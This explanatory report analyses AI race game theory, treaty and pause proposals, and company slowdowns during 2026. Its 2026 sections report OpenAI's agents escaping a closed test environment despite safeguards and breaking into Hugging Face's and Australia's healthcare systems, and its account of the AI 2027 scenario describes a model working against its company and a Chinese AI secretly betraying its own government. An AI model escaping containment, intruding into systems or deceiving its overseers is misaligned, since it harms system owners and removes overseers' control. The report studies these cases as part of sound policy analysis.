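### Carlsmith's game

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this description may make cooperation look harder than it is. He imagines a government that expects a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

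To compare the government's options, suppose it values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 20, a shared world at 60 and extinction at 0. If both sides race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 54 | 8 |
| Government races | 50 | 29 |

If the rival races, the government should race too, since racing is worth 29 and holding back is worth 8. If the rival holds back, holding back is better, because a 90 percent chance of a shared world is worth 54 and a 50 percent chance of leading the world is worth 50. If the rival sees its own choices the same way, neither side gains by being the first to race, so mutual restraint is stable even without enforcement, though mutual racing is stable too. *The Manhattan Trap* describes this situation as a trust dilemma, also known in game theory as a stag hunt.

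With these values, the government has to be at least 84 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it holds back itself. If losing mattered less to it, and it valued a world where its rival wins at 60 and a shared one at 80, it would only have to be 37 percent sure. Inspections help by making each side more confident that the other will hold back.

Restraint breaks down easily if one side thinks AI is safer. With the first set of values, a government that puts its own risk at 45 percent instead of 50 would race even if it knew its rival would not. Holding back would be worth only 60 even if it removed all the danger, so any government that put the risk of racing below 40 percent would race.

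Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and argue that even this should be enough to make governments act. It would not be enough for the government in the example, because racing would be worth 90. But suppose another government valued a world in which its rival won at 90 and a shared one at 95. If restraint cut the risk from 10 percent to 1, holding back would be worth 94 and racing 90. Leaders' willingness to hold back therefore depends on how bad they think losing would be as well as how dangerous they think AI is.

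A government that sees no danger may not want an agreement. Carlsmith notes that it would race whatever its rival did, and might prefer a race to everyone slowing down. But racing could also be so dangerous that restraint is the only sensible choice. If competition raised the risk to 80 percent whoever finished first, the government that minded losing less would hold back even if its rival raced.

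Other game theorists reach similar conclusions. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that growing dangers from misuse, loss of control or the spread of AI could create conditions for cooperation. In a mathematical model from RAND, each government also weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks.

### A draft treaty

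Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have written the text of a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country, with sanctions if necessary. The treaty has three main limits:

- **Training:** Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and training runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴.
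- **Chips:** Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Research:** Countries would outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars, would remain legal.

The ban on research is the most controversial part, but the other limits would not stay effective for long without it. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the upper training limit. But if better methods keep cutting the computing needed to a third each year, then after three years the same chips could match today's largest permitted model in about ten weeks. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which alone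 cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Carlsmith is more doubtful. He thinks a government could enforce a ban at home but would struggle to rule out a secret state laboratory abroad. He also thinks the surveillance needed to be sure would itself be frightening. He expects limits on computing power to hold for at least a few years, but doubts they could hold for decades.

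The draft might require a halt lasting decades. The conditions for lifting it could include years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the methods will work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger a lot but might not be enough. They also expect governments to need years to deal with unemployment and concentrated power.

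Another of their possible conditions, a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously, matters more for bargaining. If only that project took the decisive step, no state would take it alone. Without such a project, the race could restart when the halt ended, however much alignment research had improved. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty and that governments are not yet willing to adopt it, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

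### Breakout

Breakout succeeds if it is faster than the response. In the earlier example of runaway growth, suppose the decisive level is 16. The table shows how long a state would take to reach that level at full speed from the level an agreement allows.

| Level the agreement allows | Months from there to 16 | If rivals need 8 months to stop it | If rivals need 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.5 | They succeed | They succeed |
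| 8 | 7.5 | Too late | They succeed |
| 12 | 2.5 | Too late | Too late |

A state is more tempted to leave as the permitted level approaches the threshold, because others would have less time to stop it. Each side knows its rival faces the same temptation. In Carlsmith's game, this could lower a government's confidence in its rival below the 84 percent it needs, so it might leave first even if it would have preferred to stay.

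Faster detection lets an agreement safely allow a higher level. If rivals need four months to notice a violation and four more to respond, the agreement can safely allow a level of 4 but not 8. If they can notice it in one month, 8 is also safe. Agreements that let capability keep rising, like Plan A, therefore need detection or response to become faster too. An agreement with a fixed ceiling doesn't need this unless someone is secretly improving their methods.

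Secret research shortens the warning rivals get. If a state officially at level 4 has privately worked out methods that would take it to level 8 as soon as it used all its chips, its rivals would think they had nearly two years to react when they had seven and a half months.

A secret project could also overtake the official ones without anyone openly leaving the agreement. Carlsmith calculates that if methods kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues found, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects a pause to slow the search for better methods, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but thinks AI that does research might speed it up again.

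The number of chips a state can hide therefore matters a lot. *Introducing Plan A* describes how each country would move its chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors could inspect them. The United States could then be confident that it had accounted for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the leading project had a fifth of the world's total before it paused, the secret one would need about three and a half years to catch up at the rate Carlsmith uses. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team disagreed, and remains quite uncertain, about secret projects.

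The MIRI draft would leave existing chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, which Scher and colleagues admit makes breakout faster. If countries dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, a state that left the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft relies on inspections to reveal secret violations, and on diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the offending project to counter open ones. Such disruption raises the same doubts about sabotage as before.

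### When the limit ends

Even if nobody cheats, an agreement may not last. Plan A's co-author cites another colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 7 percent a year, and a twenty-year halt would have one chance in four of surviving intact, a thirty-year halt one in eight. The co-author also estimates a risk of about 20 percent that a secret project would overtake Plan A or be on course to do so.

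A breakdown could leave the world worse off than if it had never slowed down. The co-author calls the chips that countries build during a slowdown "dry tinder", because they would make a new race faster. This is the overhang problem again, and Plan A deliberately increases it by letting countries add chips so that developers can use safer but less efficient designs.

Plan A would put each country's new chips where that country cannot defend them. American chips would go to Mongolia, on China's border, and Chinese chips to Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Both would then rely on smaller reserves, whose proportions would reflect the balance of power before the deal.

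The scheme makes leaving less rewarding and, if it works, keeps a breakdown from suddenly favouring one side. AI progress would not resume at its original pace, however. If methods had become nine times as efficient in the meantime, the same reserves would do nine times as much work. Each government would also have to believe that the other had no further reserves, and persuade its voters to accept expensive infrastructure next to a rival.

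If an agreement has a fixed end date, a declining state may attack just before it, as in the bargaining models. An agreement that ends when certain conditions are met, as in the MIRI draft, avoids a known date, but states may disagree about whether they have met the conditions, and the leader may suspect the follower of stalling. Carlsmith prefers limits that continue at every new level of capability, with approval for each step. These limits come closest to still applying at the decisive step, but they bring back the problem of showing secret methods to inspectors.

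How countries use a slowdown may matter more than how long it lasts. One of Plan A's co-authors puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out the plan well, 50 percent if they only cap computing power for ten years, and 20 percent if they do not slow down. These are one person's guesses about a plan that person helped write, but a simple cap would indeed slow safety research too. A pause that started too early could also use up political support.

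Even a well-run slowdown might not prevent a rapid shift in power. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox write that it would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". If one country gained much more from that growth than the other, power could shift rapidly between them without anyone building superintelligence.

### Scenarios and simulated races

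Scenarios and games can test whether a sequence of events is consistent and reveal what players overlook, but they cannot measure how likely those events are. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write *AI 2027*. They wrote one ending in which the race continues and another in which the leading company slows down, though they do not recommend everything in the slowdown ending.

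In that ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival when it discovers that its best model may be working against the company. A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain goes back to a safer model that speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and by December 2027 its lead is gone. Meanwhile, the American government takes computing power from five other companies and sells most of it to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent, five times as much as China's leading company has.

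China fears that the United States will now build an insurmountable lead. It wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if they don't, but the first talks achieve nothing. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. The two countries agree on a treaty only in July, after both have developed superhuman AI and begun building up their militaries.

The story partly supports both sides of the argument about leads. OpenBrain can risk slowing down because the government gives it far more computing power, but the same transfer brings the two countries closer to war. The treaty comes from the countries' AIs, not from the slowdown. They agree to design a new AI that will enforce the terms whatever anyone later orders, and both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only that AI. This solves the commitment problem only because the writers assume such an enforcer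 is possible. The Chinese AI also secretly betrays its own government during the negotiations.

Games are less tidy because players can surprise the designers. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, played between 2020 and 2024 for almost 200 hours in total. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens.

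Players often reached international agreements but repeatedly struggled to keep them intact. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The game's three senior facilitators concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Those conclusions may partly reflect the game's rules, since its designers decided which technologies lead to which others and built it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks.

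Players can miss the consequences of an obvious move. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China to protect its lead. Within an hour of play, according to the moderator, this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

RAND's exercises give a closer look at how American officials might decide. Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions using nine crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one of these crises. Players learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build, within a year, AI that matches people at most mental work. An American company then says it has already built such AI and asks the government for help.

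Players who thought being first would bring a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even if these made relations with China less stable. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Carlsmith's game predicts this split. But all the players were advising an American president, so the exercise provides little evidence about how China would respond.

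The players also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, and those who expected a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

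## The slowdowns of 2026

AI companies began to slow down deliberately in 2026, though on a much smaller scale than in any of the scenarios. OpenAI interrupted some of its training in August and again in September, and Anthropic put off training its next model in November. Over the same months, employees, chief executives and heads of government signed statements about the danger of moving too fast.

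### The promises

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing such tools without waiting for the government. A later copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,386 names and includes a comment from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who warned that the idea works only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

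In September Amodei went further and called for slower progress now. Besides the recent acceleration, he cited the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

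1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access to its work on much the same terms as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
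3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Only the third step deals with rival states, and no company can carry it out.

The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council, thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Investors add to the pressure to keep racing, and shares in AI companies fell that week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay the company's stock market listing. But by the end of the month OpenAI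 was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Governments mostly asked for oversight. On 21 September the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories want mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold. By the next day, 21 countries had signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. Such an institution could provide the agreed limit that a threat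 of sabotage needs, but it would have little effect without the two leading countries.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies should set up: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding", and none of the terms Mascellino describes limits the pace of development. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

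In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which the French president's office published on 9 November 2026, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The framework could eventually help states agree on how capable a model is, which they would have to do before they could limit it.

### What OpenAI held back

In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test. On 18 August, the company announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

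The pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued. The company was worried about the attack and about tests suggesting that Astra, a coming model, might have "critical" cyber capabilities.

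In September, OpenAI's agents again escaped from a closed test environment despite the improved safeguards, and the company stopped training a second time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). A spokesperson said training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In the same article, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said it had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing away from training.

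In November OpenAI published its own account. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company confirmed a pause in training and evaluation and had learned that isolated computing environments were not enough to contain highly capable models.

These reports agree, but they all depend on OpenAI's own statements, and the length of the second pause is unclear. The pauses did not delay Astra for long, since by November Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on its own staff's work. Moving 10 percent of the computing would not slow research much either. If progress depends on the square root of computing, as in the earlier example, it would slow by about 5 percent as long as people do the research.

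### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced two measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The larger is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wants to use the time mainly to protect the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

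The other measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a regulator extend it substantially. This "speed limit" is one of five elements he wants in legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

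Outsiders can't easily tell how far the pretraining delay sets Anthropic back. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post that quotes the announcement, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of their training. Another replied that somebody at the company would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could answer the question better than either reader if Anthropic let them publish the date when the run would otherwise have started.

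Even a real six-week delay may set progress back by less than six weeks, for the same reason that a longer pause creates an overhang. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year and methods keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues found, a run that starts six weeks late could use about 17 percent more computing power and get 13 percent more out of each unit.

### How the delays compare with the pace of progress

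Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead, or about a third of the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimated. But if other American companies don't slow down too, their progress limits how much the national lead can shrink.

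The delays look smaller beside the pace of progress. The length of the software tasks that the best models can complete has recently doubled about every three months. At that rate, it would grow by these amounts during each delay:

| Delay | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 11 percent |
| Six weeks | 38 percent |
| 60 days | 58 percent |
| 90 days | 98 percent |

Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' statement, wrote in a comment that at the current pace, new models that significantly increase the consequences of misuse would arrive "every couple of weeks." If four companies took turns, each would produce one about every two months. A 14-day wait would then cover a quarter of the time between one company's models. With a 90-day wait, a company would produce each model's successor before it could use the original for research.

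A waiting period also delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues with the older model. Suppose a new model does research 1.5 times as fast as the last one. In 14 days the old model does what the new one would have done in 9.3, so the wait costs only 4.7 days. The cost depends on how much better the new model is:

| New model's research speed, compared with the old one | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
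|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 18 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The bottom row shows why a waiting period deserves attention despite the small numbers. Delaying one training run postpones everything after it only once, whereas a waiting period applies to every new model, including those that AI builds, and slows progress most when a model is a big improvement on the last. It resembles the minimum time between model generations discussed earlier. Of the measures that companies adopted or proposed in 2026, it comes closest to slowing the decisive step, but 14 days is too short for a rival state to respond usefully.

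It would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would struggle to show what a piece of research was for. A company might use its new model to make training cheaper or to study alignment and learn something that made the next model more capable.

### Objections to voluntary slowing

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. Amodei himself describes it as a "first small step". Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from the point of no return, the waits would add 84 days in total. He calls this optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress during the waits. If research continues and each model works 1.5 times as fast as the last, the total is only 28 days. With the same assumptions,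 waits of 60 to 90 days would add four to six months, which is more useful but would require a law.

Häggström also complains that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to as well. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. For now he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

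A reader of StanislavKrym's post defends Amodei with illustrative numbers. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60 percent chance when only others do, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This assumes that a halt at Anthropic would not change what anyone else did. Suppose instead that it might lead to a general slowdown, which would go well 95 percent of the time. Stopping alone would then be the better choice if the chance of causing that slowdown were above about 57 percent. Nobody knows the real chance. Leaders of rival companies promptly endorsed a slowdown in September, but their endorsements don't suggest that the chance is that high, because they endorsed a joint slowdown and not one that they would have to begin.

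Mark Brakel (2026) argues in *We must pressure AI companies* that private AI companies cannot be trusted to police themselves and that governments should press them to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. He also wants governments to invest in verification hardware for a future deal that includes the United States and China. Brakel works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

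OpenAI's record supports him. Its first new safeguards failed within weeks, and the company itself decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume training. Chen replied that the known break-outs were accidents from one cluster of tests in May and June, and that OpenAI had dropped the flawed procedures and now monitored all training runs. This is a fair answer about the earlier cases, but it doesn't explain the new escape in September.

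Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey a new safety law. Brakel had also warned against shielding companies from liability.

Safety rules could also entrench the companies already ahead. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that favour itself. Large companies can more easily afford auditors and embedded evaluators. An agreement among the leading companies to limit their pace could also preserve their ranking, and competition law usually makes such agreements difficult.

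The waiting period is less open to this criticism because it would apply only to models that advance the frontier. A follower could use its own new model for research immediately, which would help it catch up. But Chinese followers would benefit too, and American law would not bind them even when they took the lead.

Amodei argues that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this convincing and lists three measures before Congress that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He is less convinced by Anthropic's claim that its example improves the industry, because competing for the lead also encourages others to race.

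### What changed between Washington and Beijing

Amodei's answer about China may reassure Americans, but it makes his plan less useful for bargaining. He says pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up the American lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its pace for a year. China would catch up if it continued at full speed, so keeping the six-month lead would require chip controls that halved China's pace too. China would then lose six months of progress to a limit it never accepted. By Monteiro and Debs's reasoning, that could provoke a war.

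The chip controls already restrict Chinese companies much more than American companies have restricted themselves through measures such as Anthropic's six-week delay. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centres entirely.

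The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

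A hotline between governments could prevent an AI incident from being mistaken for an attack. OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's national healthcare system. If they had broken into a Chinese government system instead, Chinese officials might have thought the United States was attacking. The US government could use a hotline to explain such an incident only if it knew about it, and the Australian government says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify it. For a hotline to work, each country would need to require companies to report incidents much faster.

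A hotline can help B understand what A's systems have just done, but it does not address a commitment problem, because it does not limit A's future strength or make A's promises more credible. A firm rule about human control of weapons might help more if it made each side less afraid of a sudden strike, but the two sides would have to agree on its terms and find a way to check compliance.

There is little reason to credit the slowdowns with any of this diplomacy. The order of events matters:

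| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Employees publish their statement; OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 21 September | Leaders publish their joint statement |
| September | Xi visits the United States; the White House announces steps towards a hotline |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses again; six companies sign the White House accord |
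| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; the new chip rule takes effect |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait |

OpenAI first paused nearly four weeks before Amodei's September essay, so the essay cannot have caused that pause. Anthropic announced its delay after both meetings between Trump and Xi, so Chinese leaders could hardly have responded to it at either one. OpenAI's August pause came before the September visit, but two weeks of safety work at one company would give Beijing little reason to change its policy.

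The attacks by AI agents are a more likely common cause. They led directly to OpenAI's pauses, and Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. The leaders who signed the joint statement also cited AI systems that had bypassed safeguards and entered real systems without permission. The White House accord calls for companies to prevent this. Fear of accidents may therefore have encouraged both slower training and new contacts with China, without either causing the other.

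The two companies clearly lost some training time to the slowdowns, and talk of a wider slowdown probably contributed to the fall in AI shares in September. The slowdowns have not yet visibly affected the pace of progress. In October, a month after Amodei's first essay, METR still found the doubled pace at Anthropic. Anthropic's pretraining delay only began in November, so its effect on new models would not appear until 2027.
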